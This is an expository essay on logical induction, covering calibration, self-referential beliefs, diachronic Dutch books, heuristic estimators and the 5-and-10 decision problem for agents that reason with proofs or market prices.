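A forecaster is calibrated if about 80% of the claims they give a probability near 0.8 turn out to be true. The calibration theorem for logical inductors covers any efficiently listed sequence of claims that PA settles. Each claim whose price on its own day is between a and b gets a weight, which is smaller near the edges so that the selection is continuous. The theorem requires these weights to add up to infinity. If the weighted fraction of true claims converges, its limit is between a and b. If it doesn't converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to some number in that range infinitely often.

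In the second case, a reasoner can look badly calibrated most of the time even if its prices are right. Garrabrant and colleagues describe claims in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where all the claims in a cluster say that the same remote digit of pi is even. A reasoner that can't predict these digits should give each claim a probability of 0.5. But each cluster, once complete, makes up just over 90% of all the claims so far, so the fraction of true claims is above 90% if the latest digit was even and below 10% if it was odd. If both outcomes keep occurring, the fraction will keep moving between these extremes, although 0.5 was the right price throughout.

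Checking fewer claims solves this problem. The average difference between price and truth converges to 0 if the selected claims are far enough apart that an efficient program can find out whether each one was true before the market has to price the next. Garrabrant and colleagues similarly relax their definition of pseudorandomness by considering only weightings that put limited total weight on the claims that arrive while an earlier one is unsettled. If the digits are unpredictable in this sense, the prices of the clustered claims approach 50 cents.

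Calibration alone doesn't require much skill. A forecaster who knows that four claims are true and a fifth is false can give all five a probability of 0.8 and be perfectly calibrated. A logical inductor can't do this forever if an efficient program can pick out the true claims, because a trader would buy only those. More generally, for any weighting of the kind used to define pseudorandomness, the average difference between price and truth converges to 0 if it converges at all.

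### Claims that PA leaves open

If PA neither proves nor refutes φ, then P∞(φ) is strictly between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues call this non-dogmatism. If the price went to 0, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, and so on, spending at most $1 in total. Because PA doesn't refute φ, there would always be a plausible world in which φ is true and all these shares pay, so the trader would exploit the market. If the price went to 1, a trader could do the same by selling.

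If PA is consistent, each claim of the form "no proof of a contradiction has n or fewer symbols" is a theorem. By provability induction, the nth claim's price on day n approaches 1. But the price of "PA is consistent", which generalizes these claims, converges to something below 1. The limit therefore violates Gaifman's condition, which would give "PA is consistent" probability 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any consistent list of axioms that a program can print, even an infinite one, a logical inductor's limiting joint probability for the first n axioms stays above some positive number that doesn't depend on n. This holds for PA even if the inductor starts with only the rules of logic. Non-dogmatism for single sentences isn't enough to guarantee this. If the inductor treated PA's axioms as independent coin tosses, each would have a probability of 1/2, but the first n would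 have a joint probability of 2⁻ⁿ, which goes to 0. A computable Bayesian can't keep the joint probability of PA's axioms above a positive number, which is why a troll can keep moving its beliefs.

The same property gives the limit an advantage over the universal semimeasure M, which Solomonoff induction uses for prediction. For a finite string σ of 0s and 1s, M(σ) is the probability that a computer that can run any program will print output beginning with σ when it is fed random bits. If a 20-bit program prints 010101… forever, every initial part of that sequence has a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. M is only a semimeasure because the computer may stop printing after σ, so the probabilities of σ followed by 0 and σ followed by 1 can add up to less than M(σ).

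We can compare the two by adding sentences b₁, b₂ and so on that don't appear in the axioms, and letting them stand for observed bits. There is a constant C > 0 such that P∞(σ) is at least C × M(σ) for every string σ. If C were 1/1,000, for example, the limit's total loss on a sequence of any length, measured as the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it assigns to that sequence, would be at most about 10 bits more than M's.

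The reverse isn't true, because the limit gives a positive probability to the set of complete consistent extensions of PA, while M gives this set probability 0. If M gave it a positive probability, a computer fed coin tosses would have a positive chance of printing such an extension, which is impossible. This comparison concerns only the limit, so it doesn't show how well the prices on day 1,000 predict the next bit.

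### No computable deadline

No program can find, for every sentence φ and margin ε, a day after which φ's price stays within ε of its limit. If one could, the limiting prices P∞ would form a computable coherent prior for PA, which is impossible.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger result, which applies even to a program that only has to be right about theorems. Suppose program B always outputs a day, and if φ is a theorem, its price stays above 1 − ε after that day. To find out whether φ is a theorem, run two searches at once:

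1. Look for a proof of φ.
2. Look for a whole number m and a day n, later than the day B gives for φ and margin 1/m, on which φ costs at most 1 − 1/m.

If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second can't. If φ isn't a theorem, its price converges to a limit below 1, by non-dogmatism, so the second search succeeds once m is large enough. Running both searches would therefore decide whether any given sentence is a theorem of PA, which no program can do.

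Provability induction has no computable deadline either. Suppose a program always output a day when given an efficiently listed sequence of sentences, and if the sentences were all theorems, the prices were within ε of 1 from that day on. The constant list φ, φ, φ, … is efficiently listed, and it is a list of theorems if φ is a theorem. So the program, applied to constant lists, would do what B was supposed to do.

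This rules out a general method for bounding how long prices take to converge, but someone could still prove a bound for a particular sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a tradeoff between how long a logical inductor takes to compute each day's prices and how many days the prices take to converge, but they do not work out the details.

### Convergence for a computable Bayesian

Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) defend a different convergence result in *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*. Their reasoner has a computable prior over endless streams of data, such as coin tosses, and updates by conditioning. By a classical theorem of Paul Lévy's, its estimate of a quantity converges to the true value with probability 1. Critics such as the philosopher Gordon Belot object that we learn little from this about where convergence fails, only that failure has probability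 0.

The reply relies on a result from *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2024). A test gives each stream a score, possibly infinite. For a Schnorr test, a program can approximate the scores from below and compute their average under the prior. A stream is Schnorr random if all these tests give it finite scores. Among streams that meet a weaker condition of typicality, the reasoner's estimates of all these scores converge to the true values exactly when the stream is Schnorr random. The estimates therefore fail to converge to the true values only on streams that are atypical in a way that a program can detect.

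This reasoner converges to the truth, while a logical inductor's price for an open question converges to a number between 0 and 1. But the Bayesian result has exceptions, including the stream that gives the truth value of every sentence of arithmetic in turn. Any computable prior gives probability 0 to the set of complete consistent extensions of PA, which contains this stream, and a program can detect any stream outside the set by finding a contradiction with PA. The true stream is therefore atypical even by the weaker condition, so the theorem does not apply to it. A logical inductor's prices converge whatever the deductive process publishes.

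For some Schnorr random streams, every quantity of this kind has a computable rate of convergence. With fair coin tosses, though, the proof covers only a set of streams with probability 0, and Huttegger and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for the others. They also consider a wider class of quantities, whose averages are finite but may not be computable. In some settings, whenever the estimates of all these quantities converge on a stream, at least one quantity has no computable rate of convergence. Even when a computable rate exists, the reasoner may not be able to tell from the data so far which program computes it.

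### Acting on day n

Someone who has to bet today on a conjecture priced at 93 cents has no general way to tell how close that price is to its limit, though this isn't quite what they need to know.

A price of 10 cents on a remote digit of pi being a 7 is sensible to bet at, even though it is at least 10 cents away from its limit of $0 or $1. The bettor needs today's price to reflect the patterns that an efficient method could have found by now. The theorems guarantee this for large enough n, but the bettor can't learn from them whether today's n is large enough.

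The bettor can look at the market's record. If about 93% of similar claims priced near 93 cents have turned out to be true, that is some reason to trust the price. The strength of this evidence depends on how independent the claims were, because even a billion of them may all have depended on a single digit of pi.

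## Beliefs about one's own present and future beliefs

A logical inductor has to publish a price for the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents", but every price is wrong. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true, so a share pays $1 and is worth buying. If the price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false, so a share pays nothing and is worth selling.

For each day n, the sentence χₙ is true exactly when its own price that day is below 50 cents. A trader with discontinuous orders could always profit on these sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if orders must be continuous, the price of χₙ on day n approaches 50 cents as n grows. Consider a trader that buys up to one share of χₙ at 45 cents or less, nothing at 47 cents or more, and a fraction in between. It never holds more than one unsettled share, so its risk is limited. Whenever it buys, the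 price is below 50 cents, so χₙ is true and the trader gains at least 53 cents per share. If the price were 45 cents or less on infinitely many days, this trader would exploit the market. A similar trader that sells at high prices keeps the price from staying above 50 cents by any fixed margin.

The price still has to fall on one side of 50 cents. Suppose one trader orders 1,000 × (0.5 − p) shares at a price of p dollars, buying or selling at most one share, while another buys 0.2 shares at any price. If they have equal weight, their orders cancel at 50.02 cents, where χₙ is false. The first trader then gains about 10 cents and the second loses the same amount. If the second trader always sold 0.2 shares instead, the orders would cancel at 49.98 cents and χₙ would be true. A steeper order would bring the price closer to 50 cents, but the side on which it falls would still depend on everyone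 else's orders.

A trader could profit without limit from the price's last decimals only by predicting which side of the threshold the price will fall on. Suppose the threshold is 50 cents and an efficient program could pick out a set of days such that the price was just below 50 cents on 70% of them. Buying on those days would earn about 20 cents per share on average, and the market would have to adjust until this stopped working. If the threshold is 80 cents, the price approaches 80 cents, and the fraction of these sentences that are true comes arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often. The price therefore has to fall below the threshold more often than above it.

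### The 2013 result on probabilistic reflection

An earlier result had already shown that probabilities can handle sentences like these. It came out of a workshop at which, according to MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that arithmetic can't define its own truth. Yudkowsky described the result in a post, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). The idea is to add a symbol P to the language and look for a coherent assignment of probabilities that is almost right about itself. It should satisfy two principles for every sentence φ, including sentences that mention P:

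- If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.
- If P("a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b") > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

Yudkowsky's example is the sentence "you assign this statement a probability less than 30%". The only consistent probability for it is 0.3. If the reasoner could be certain that its probability was exactly 0.3, it would conclude that the sentence was false and give it probability 0, but that would make the sentence true. The principles only require certainty about open intervals, so the reasoner can be sure that its probability is between 0.2999 and 0.3001. It then assigns about a 30% chance that its probability is slightly under 0.3 and a 70% chance that it is slightly over.

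A reader of the post noticed that the theorem, as first drafted, didn't cover sentences that mention P. This made it trivial, because an assignment of only 0s and 1s would have satisfied it. The proof did cover those sentences, and such an assignment fails for them. Suppose G is the sentence "P(G) < 0.5" and has probability 0. Then P(G) is below 0.5, so the first principle makes the reasoner certain of G, which contradicts G having probability 0.

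The proof uses Kakutani's theorem, which is related to the fixed point theorem used to find a logical inductor's prices. It maps each coherent assignment to the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every correct interval statement about the original assignment. Kakutani's theorem implies that some assignment belongs to its own set, and that assignment satisfies the first principle. The second principle follows from the first and coherence.

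Yudkowsky acknowledged that the proof doesn't show how to compute the assignment. For a theory that includes PA, no proof could, because no program can compute any coherent assignment for PA. The reader who noticed the error in the theorem was also dissatisfied that the draft didn't show P to be definable in the original language, but allowed that this might be too much to ask. So the 2013 result shows that beliefs about one's own beliefs need not be contradictory, but a reasoner with limited time can't use it directly.

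In *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, Catrin Campbell-Moore gives some self-referential sentences only a range of probabilities. She argues for using a truth predicate to state principles about knowing one's own probabilities, because the naive versions lead to contradiction. A range avoids the paradox, but a bettor who needs a single price still has to choose one.

Logical inductors have single prices that a program can compute, and they satisfy an approximate version of the 2013 principles. Take an efficiently listed sequence of sentences φₙ, bounds aₙ and bₙ that an efficient program can supply, and a margin δₙ that shrinks to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is an error εₙ, also shrinking to 0, such that:

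- if Pₙ(φₙ) is inside the bounds by more than δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") > 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) is outside them by more than δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") < εₙ.

They call this introspection. It does not constrain the price of the interval statement when Pₙ(φₙ) is within δₙ of a bound. This exception is necessary for the self-referential sentences χₙ, because their prices approach the threshold they mention.

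### Today's price and the price expected later

A reasoner can also have beliefs about its future prices. An ordinary Bayesian's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities it might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Suppose a detective thinks there is a 50% chance that tomorrow's laboratory report will match Miss Scarlet's fingerprints. A match would raise his probability that she is guilty to 0.9, and no match would lower it to 0.3. His probability today must therefore be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. He can expect the report to change this probability, but not to raise or lower it on average.

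The corresponding theorem for logical inductors needs a definition of expected value. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, the expectation on day n is

Eₙ(X) = the average of Pₙ("X > i/n") over i = 0, 1, …, n − 1.

With n = 4, for example, suppose the prices of "X > 0", "X > 0.25", "X > 0.5" and "X > 0.75" are 1, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. The expectation is then 2.4/4 = 0.6. If f(n) is a later day, which a program must be able to work out without too much computation, the theorem says that

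Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ("the price of φₙ on day f(n)") approaches 0 as n grows.

To see why, suppose φ costs 50 cents today while the expected value of its price next week is 60 cents. A trader can buy one share of φ and sell, for 60 cents, a contract that pays next week's price. The contract is a bundle of small shares in sentences such as "next week's price is above 0.25", so its payout is correct to within 1/n of a dollar. If φ costs 20 cents next week, for example, the trader sells the share for 20 cents and owes 20 cents on the contract. The two amounts match at any price, so the trader keeps the original 10 cents, apart from the rounding error. A trader that could do this forever would exploit the market.

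The theorem allows large changes. The 10-cent price of "this remote digit of pi is a 7" can jump to $0 or $1 later, because the expected later price is 0.1 × $1 + 0.9 × $0, which is also 10 cents.

A further theorem, which Garrabrant and colleagues call self-trust, concerns cases where the later price turns out to be high. Roughly, it says that

Pₙ(φₙ given that φₙ's price on day f(n) is above p) is at least p,

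up to an error that goes to 0. Suppose "next week's price of φ is above 95 cents" costs 10 cents today. Then "φ is true, and next week's price of φ is above 95 cents" should cost at least 9.5 cents. If it costs 5 cents instead, a trader can buy one share of it and sell 0.95 shares of the claim about next week's price for 9.5 cents, which leaves 4.5 cents in hand. If next week's price is 95 cents or less, neither claim pays anything. If it is higher, the trader owes 95 cents but holds a share that is now as good as a share of φ, and can sell it for more than 95 cents.

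The exact theorem replaces "above p" with a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the later price passes p. Without this change the theorem would be false. Let φ be the sentence "the price of this sentence on day f(n) is below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, φ is false, so today's probability conditional on such a price should be close to 0, not the 0.5 or more that the theorem would otherwise require. In this case the earlier reasoner is right not to defer to its later price. But if the later price is only known to be extremely close to 50 cents, a probability of about 0.5 is reasonable, and the gradual weight makes the theorem apply to this case instead.

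These theorems have the same limitation as the convergence theorems, which is that nobody can compute the day from which the errors are small. They also cover only beliefs, and trusting a successor's choices takes more than trusting its probabilities.

### The Dutch book that is supposed to require Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule has its own betting argument, which David Lewis devised and Paul Teller published in 1973. It is diachronic, meaning that the bookie places bets at different times. Suppose a reasoner gives a claim E a probability of 0.5 and gives another claim H a probability of 0.6 conditional on E. By Bayes' rule, the reasoner should give H a probability of 0.6 after learning E. Instead, it plans to move to 0.4. A bookie who knows the plan can do the following:

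1. Today, sell the reasoner a share of H for 60 cents, on the condition that the sale is void if E turns out to be false.
2. Today, buy 0.2 shares of "not E" from the reasoner for 10 cents.
3. If the reasoner learns E, buy the share of H back at the new price of 40 cents.

If E is true, the bookie gains 20 cents on H and loses 10 cents on "not E". If E is false, the first sale is void, and the bookie gains 10 cents on "not E". The reasoner therefore loses 10 cents either way.

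The argument assumes that the reasoner's beliefs change only because it learns, with certainty, one proposition from a list that both parties have in advance. It also assumes that the bookie knows how the reasoner will respond to each item on the list. The bookie needs to know E today to write the condition into the first bet. If the reasoner's probability for H changes because it has thought for another hour, there may be no such E.

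The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had already questioned this assumption for ordinary perception. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), he describes someone looking at a piece of cloth by candlelight. The look changes the person's probabilities for green, blue and violet from 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 to 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The person has learned something, but no sentence about the cloth has become certain. Jeffrey's rule keeps the probabilities conditional on each color fixed and averages them, weighted by the new color probabilities. If the chance that the cloth will sell tomorrow is 0.4 for green or blue and 0.8 for violet, the probability of a sale falls from 0.56 to 0.42.

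Jeffrey's general view, which he called radical probabilism, holds that probabilities don't have to rest on anything the reasoner is certain of. Abram Demski adopted it in *Radical Probabilism* (2020) and connected it with logical induction. He argued that a reasoner can change its beliefs without conditioning, as long as it expects no net change in them. The bet on next week's price shows why this condition is necessary, because a reasoner that expects its probability to rise is selling too cheaply today.

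Taken literally, though, expecting no net change isn't enough to prevent a sure loss. Suppose a reasoner gives φ a probability of 0.5 and will move to 0.9 if a fair coin, unrelated to φ, lands heads, or to 0.1 if it lands tails. The average is 0.5, so it expects no net change. But a bookie can buy a share of "φ and heads" from it for 25 cents and sell it half a share of "heads" for 25 cents. If the coin lands heads, the bookie sells the first share for 90 cents and pays out 50 cents, gaining 40 cents. If it lands tails, neither claim pays anything. The bookie can also make the mirror-image trade with "not φ and tails", and the two trades together guarantee a gain of 40 cents.

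The reasoner's mistake is to assign φ a probability of 0.5 given heads while planning to assign it 0.9 after heads. A stronger condition, the deference to future beliefs that Demski described in 2016, rules this out. It requires that the reasoner's current probability for φ, given that its later probability for φ will be q, is also q. Bas van Fraassen defended this condition in 1984 under the name "reflection". Suppose a reasoner has coherent probabilities each day and satisfies the condition for every claim, given all of its later prices. Then any plan to trade now and close the trades later has an expected gain of zero according to the reasoner's current probabilities. No such plan can gain money in every case, because its expected gain would then be positive. This argument doesn't depend on how the reasoner arrives at its later probabilities.

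Logical inductors satisfy an approximate form of the stronger condition. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the expectations still match when both sides carry a weight between 0 and 1 that depends continuously on the later prices. A trader that bases its trades on how the market has moved therefore still finds no lasting profit.

A logical inductor can also condition on a sentence ψ. The conditional price of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, capped at 1. The cap matters early on, when "φ and ψ" might cost 12 cents and ψ only 1 cent, a ratio of 1,200%. Despite such errors, the sequence of conditional prices is a logical inductor for the theory with ψ added. A reasoner that receives ψ as a new axiom can either condition on it or let the traders respond, and both methods satisfy the logical induction criterion.

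### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can answer that Jeffrey left out propositions about the person's own beliefs. The person who looks at the cloth learns for certain that "after looking, my probabilities for the three colors are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05". If the person trusted their own eyesight beforehand, conditioning on this sentence gives the new probabilities. Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell showed in 1982 that, with a countable set of possibilities, one can represent a change of belief as conditioning in some larger space exactly when there is a fixed limit on the factor by which any possibility's probability rises. In the cloth example, the largest factor is 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3, so the condition holds.

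This reply seems adequate for the cloth, because the person can be unsure in advance how it will look, which depends on the light and on their eyes. The reply works less well for mathematical beliefs. If a reasoner knows its own program, "my probability for φ next week will be 0.42" is a claim about the output of a computation, and PA proves or refutes it. A coherent reasoner must therefore already give that claim a probability of 1 or 0. By the rule against expected changes, it should also adopt next week's probability immediately. The longer list leaves such a reasoner with nothing to learn by thinking, which is the original problem of logical omniscience.

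A Bayesian could weaken coherence and still update by conditioning. Eisenstat's prior does this, and its propositions include the order in which information arrives. This approach is therefore workable in mathematics, but it needs a model of how the reasoner will come across proofs, and Eisenstat's model is crude.

The Bayesian's second objection is harder to dismiss. Conditioning determines exactly what a reasoner should believe after each new piece of information, while the conditions on expected change only rule out some patterns of belief. Someone who has just read a proof that bears on the Riemann hypothesis can't use those conditions to work out a new probability for it. In logical induction, the traders determine the new probability, and different lists of traders can give different answers on any particular day.

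### Estimates that shouldn't predict their own errors

The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, has looked for a method that meets a similar condition without a market. In 2022 Christiano and coauthors proposed the heuristic estimator, a hypothetical program that takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess at its value. The arguments don't have to be proofs. For example, the prime number theorem suggests that there are about 1,000 primes between e^N and e^N + 1000N when N is a billion. Even proving that there are between 500 and 2,000 might take an impossibly long calculation.

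Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) propose in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* that a program that estimates mathematical quantities should not be able to predict its own errors. Their running example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. With no information about the digits, the program expects each to average 4.5, so its estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90, and after all twenty proofs it equals the true sum, 78.

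They write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π. If Π′ is a smaller set contained in Π, their first condition, iterated estimation, is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In the example, an estimator that has seen only the first proof should estimate that its estimate after two proofs will be 90.5, without working out what the second proof would show. This is the same idea as expecting no net change, but the equation must hold exactly for every expression and every set of arguments, whereas a logical inductor only has to come close for large n.

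Their other condition, error orthogonality, also covers correlations between errors and other estimates:

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0, whenever Π contains both Π₁ and Π₂.

If this product were not zero, the estimator could improve its guess at Y by adding some multiple of its guess at X, which it should have done already. Without the restriction on the arguments, the product can be nonzero. For example, suppose Π and Π₁ are empty, Π₂ contains the proof about √101, and X is that first digit. The better-informed estimate of the error in Y is 0.5, and the old estimate of X is 4.5, so the product is 2.25. This is not a flaw, because an estimator can find errors in a guess that used less information.

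A program might satisfy iterated estimation by returning its current estimate of the underlying quantity whenever it recognizes a question about one of its own later estimates. This would not make any of its other estimates more sensible. The conditions also put little constraint on estimates for simple inputs, because even the simplest equation they imply contains the estimator's own code.

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried judging an estimator by its actual errors over a known distribution of problems, instead of by its own estimates of those errors. An estimator f of a quantity Y is accurate with respect to a predictor X if the average of (Y − f(Y)) × X is zero. Suppose Y is 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator 3c₂ has the right average, and its errors are uncorrelated with its estimates. But it is not accurate with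 respect to c₁, because its error is 2c₁ and the average of 2c₁ × c₁ is 2. Anyone who knows c₁ can therefore predict the error.

This approach had problems in both of the cases they studied. For the expected product of jointly normal random variables, they proved that computing an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the ways to make a propositional formula true. They conjectured that any accurate estimator is intractable too, though approximate accuracy is feasible under some assumptions. The other case was the permanent of a matrix, a sum of products like the determinant but with every sign positive. Linear regression on three predictors gives an accurate estimator of the permanent, but it sometimes returns a negative number for a matrix whose entries are all positive, even though the permanent of such a matrix must be positive. A more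 natural estimator built from the same predictors avoids this error but isn't accurate. They concluded that the approach through average errors was unlikely to succeed.

Logical induction doesn't face the same problem with tricks, because traders can bet on the links between a sentence about a future price and the price itself. But it gives more weight to methods that have done well in the past, while Christiano and colleagues want estimates that follow from the particular arguments supplied. Two other conditions might prevent some of the tricks without traders. Linearity requires the estimate of a sum to equal the sum of the estimates, and respect for proofs requires the estimate to stay within any bounds that an argument proves. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an estimator that meets both conditions could still satisfy iterated estimation by treating questions about itself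 specially.

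## Choosing between 5 and 10: the value of an action never taken

An agent can use a logical inductor's prices to choose actions as well as to bet. The obvious rule is to compare the inductor's expected utility given each action and take the action with the highest. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017), Garrabrant showed that this rule can fail even when the choice is between getting 5 and getting 10.

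On day n the agent takes either 5 or 10, written Aₙ, and its utility is Uₙ = Aₙ/10. Taking the 5 is therefore worth 0.5, and taking the 10 is worth 1. With Eₙ for the expectations that day's prices imply, the agent's rule is

Aₙ = 5 if Eₙ(Uₙ given Aₙ = 5) > Eₙ(Uₙ given Aₙ = 10), and Aₙ = 10 otherwise.

Garrabrant describes a logical inductor with which the agent ends up taking the 5 forever, even though one would hope it would take the 10.

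### A trader that never has to pay

The agent's estimates depend on conditional bets, which, like the first bet in Lewis's Dutch book, are void if the condition is false. A trader can bet on φ given ψ at a price of q by buying one share of "φ and ψ" and selling q shares of ψ. If q is the market's conditional price, the sale brings in exactly what the purchase costs, so the trader neither gains nor loses money if ψ is false.

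Suppose that one trader starts with most of the wealth in the market. It bets heavily that taking the 5 yields 0.5 and that taking the 10 yields about 0.01. Other traders know better, and would gladly pay a cent for a contract that pays the utility of taking the 10. But they don't have enough money to move the price much. The agent compares 0.5 with 0.01 and takes the 5. The rich trader's bets about the 5 were accurate, so it breaks even on those, and its bets about the 10 are void. It has lost nothing and can do the same the next day. (This assumes that the deductive process reports each day's action and utility before the next day's trading. If the reports come later, the trader can use a sparser series of days.)

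The market still satisfies the logical induction criterion, because the traders who are right about the 10 never collect. The calibration theorems don't help either, because they compare prices with outcomes, and an action the agent doesn't take has no outcome.

The agent is a program, so "the agent takes 10" is a false mathematical claim on any day when it takes 5. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues saw intuitive reasons to expect a logical inductor to have reasonable beliefs about what would follow from false claims. The example of the rich trader shows that their criterion doesn't guarantee this.

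### Conditionals that are true but empty

Researchers had already seen this failure in agents that reason by proof. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that knows its own program and spends some time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes 5 it gets x, and if it takes 10 it gets y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. The payoffs are 5 and 10, so such a proof seems impossible, but "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, whatever B is. If the agent takes the 5, then "if it takes the 10, it gets 0" is true only because the agent doesn't take the 10.

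Löb's theorem makes this a real problem. According to the theorem, if PA proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then PA also proves P. Let P be the claim "if the agent takes 5 it gets 5, and if it takes 10 it gets 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. With enough time, the agent finds a proof and takes the 5.
2. It then gets 5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the 10, so the second half is true but empty.
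3. So if P is provable, P is true. PA can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem PA proves P.

An agent that searches for long enough will therefore always take the 5, and further thought won't correct it.

This agent takes the 5 partly because it treats the two actions differently, with the 10 as its default. An agent that treats them alike and tries short proofs first will take the 10, because the genuine proof is very short. But if someone replaces the payoff program with an equivalent one that is harder to analyze, the shortest proof is again spurious. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, a 2012 post by Vladimir Slepnev, describes an agent that fails because a malicious proof searcher gives it a valid proof of this kind. Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out the problem.

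In both versions, the agent's refusal to take the 10 keeps the bad estimate from being corrected, because it makes the conditional true in one version and voids the bets in the other.

*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein) discusses a proof-based agent that avoids the problem. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that provably leads to the current one. Suppose PA proved that this agent would not take the 10. Then PA would also prove "if it takes the 10, it gets the best outcome", because the "if" part is provably false. The agent would therefore take the 10, contradicting the proof. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that the agent won't take the 10.

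This agent needs to know whether a proof exists at all, which no program can decide in general. Its method also misjudges other programs. Suppose a program always outputs "low", although its options "high", "medium" and "low" are worth 3, 2 and 1. The method may name "medium" as the program's best option, because PA proves that the program never outputs "medium" and therefore also proves that if it outputs "medium", the best outcome follows.

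### What a proof can fix

In a comment on Garrabrant's post, Eisenstat replied that proofs can solve this instance of the 5 and 10 problem. Suppose the inductor's prices respect propositional logic and every proved sentence has a price of $1. Once the process has published "if Aₙ = 10, then Uₙ = 1", the price of "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ is not 1" must be $0. As long as the price of "Aₙ = 10" is above $0, the expected utility given 10 is then exactly 1, no matter how much money the trader betting against it has.

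*Passing Troll Bridge*, a later post, argues that the unmodified 2016 algorithm can have a similar effect. Once there is a proof that the 10 pays 1, a trader who buys the contract for a cent can't lose, so the budget rule doesn't scale down its order. Even a poor trader can then order as many contracts as it can write down, and that number quickly outgrows what the rich trader can afford to sell. The post concludes that Garrabrant's argument is invalid for the standard algorithm. It also suggests, without a proof, that someone who chose the order of the theorems could lead the agent to either action.

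Eisenstat considers the 5 and 10 problem mainly an illustration. He is more interested in decisions where the agent doesn't have enough computing power to prove what its actions lead to, and has to generalize from experience. No proof then arrives to defeat the rich trader, and he thinks these cases need new ideas. (*Bounded rational inductive agents*, which *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) proposes as an alternative to maximizing expected utility with a logical inductor, instead test what competing hypotheses promise.)

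People make such decisions all the time without much trouble. A comment on *What Would I Do?* suggests that they can do this because they assume the world has a lot of structure. The universe could be set up to reward anyone who dives into a sewer, for example, but nobody dives in to find out. A logical inductor can't assume as much structure, so it sometimes has to accept real failures in order to avoid spurious estimates.

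### Taking every action some of the time

Another commenter on Garrabrant's post suggested bringing in new traders before each decision, with enough wealth to keep the price of every action above some minimum. Eisenstat answered that this wouldn't make the rich trader lose any money, because its bets are settled only if the agent actually takes the 10, whatever probability the market gives that action.

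Uncertainty about its hardware doesn't guarantee that an agent will correctly value an action it doesn't take, either. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a hypothetical agent that is almost certain to take the worse of two actions and will take the better one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. The agent should expect to be damaged if it takes the better action, so that action may look worse.

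The repair that Garrabrant considers is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent really does take each action with at least a small probability ε, such as 0.01. The rule becomes:

1. If "the agent takes 5" costs less than ε, take 5.
2. If "the agent takes 10" costs less than ε, take 10.
3. Otherwise, compare the expected utilities as before.

Proof-based agents can use a similar safeguard called the chicken rule. If the agent proves that it won't take an action, it takes that action.

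"The agent takes 10" now behaves like the self-referential sentences χₙ, because a price below ε makes it true. If the rich trader holds the estimate for the 10 near 0, the price of this claim settles near ε, and the agent takes the 10 on about one day in 100. The market can't predict which days, and on each of them the rich trader owes $1 on every contract it sold for a cent, so it can't keep holding the estimate near 0. According to Garrabrant, the agent converges to taking the 10 on all but a fraction ε of days.

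The obvious drawback is that the agent also keeps taking actions it has good reason to avoid. *Musings on Exploration* gives examples such as launching a nuclear arsenal and flying downward when already near the ground. An agent that tries a fatal action with probability 0.01 at each decision has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000 decisions. A commenter points out that the agents on different days can be separate agents, so that most of the exploration happens in the lifetimes of simpler ones. An agent could then learn from others' accidents, but no agent would explore less.

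Estimates for rare actions are also less accurate, because dividing by a probability of 0.01 turns an error of 0.002 into an error of 0.2.

*Musings on Exploration* favors an agent that explores only when it expects the information to be worth the risk. Garrabrant's setup can't represent this, because each day has a separate utility, and nothing the agent learns or breaks today counts toward tomorrow's. An agent that explores only when it expects a benefit can also get stuck. The post cites Leike and Hutter's work on an idealized Bayesian agent whose prior makes it nearly certain that any departure from a fixed series of actions leads to hell. The agent never departs from the series, so it never finds out whether the prior is right, which is much the same failure as the rich trader causes.

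### When others predict the agent

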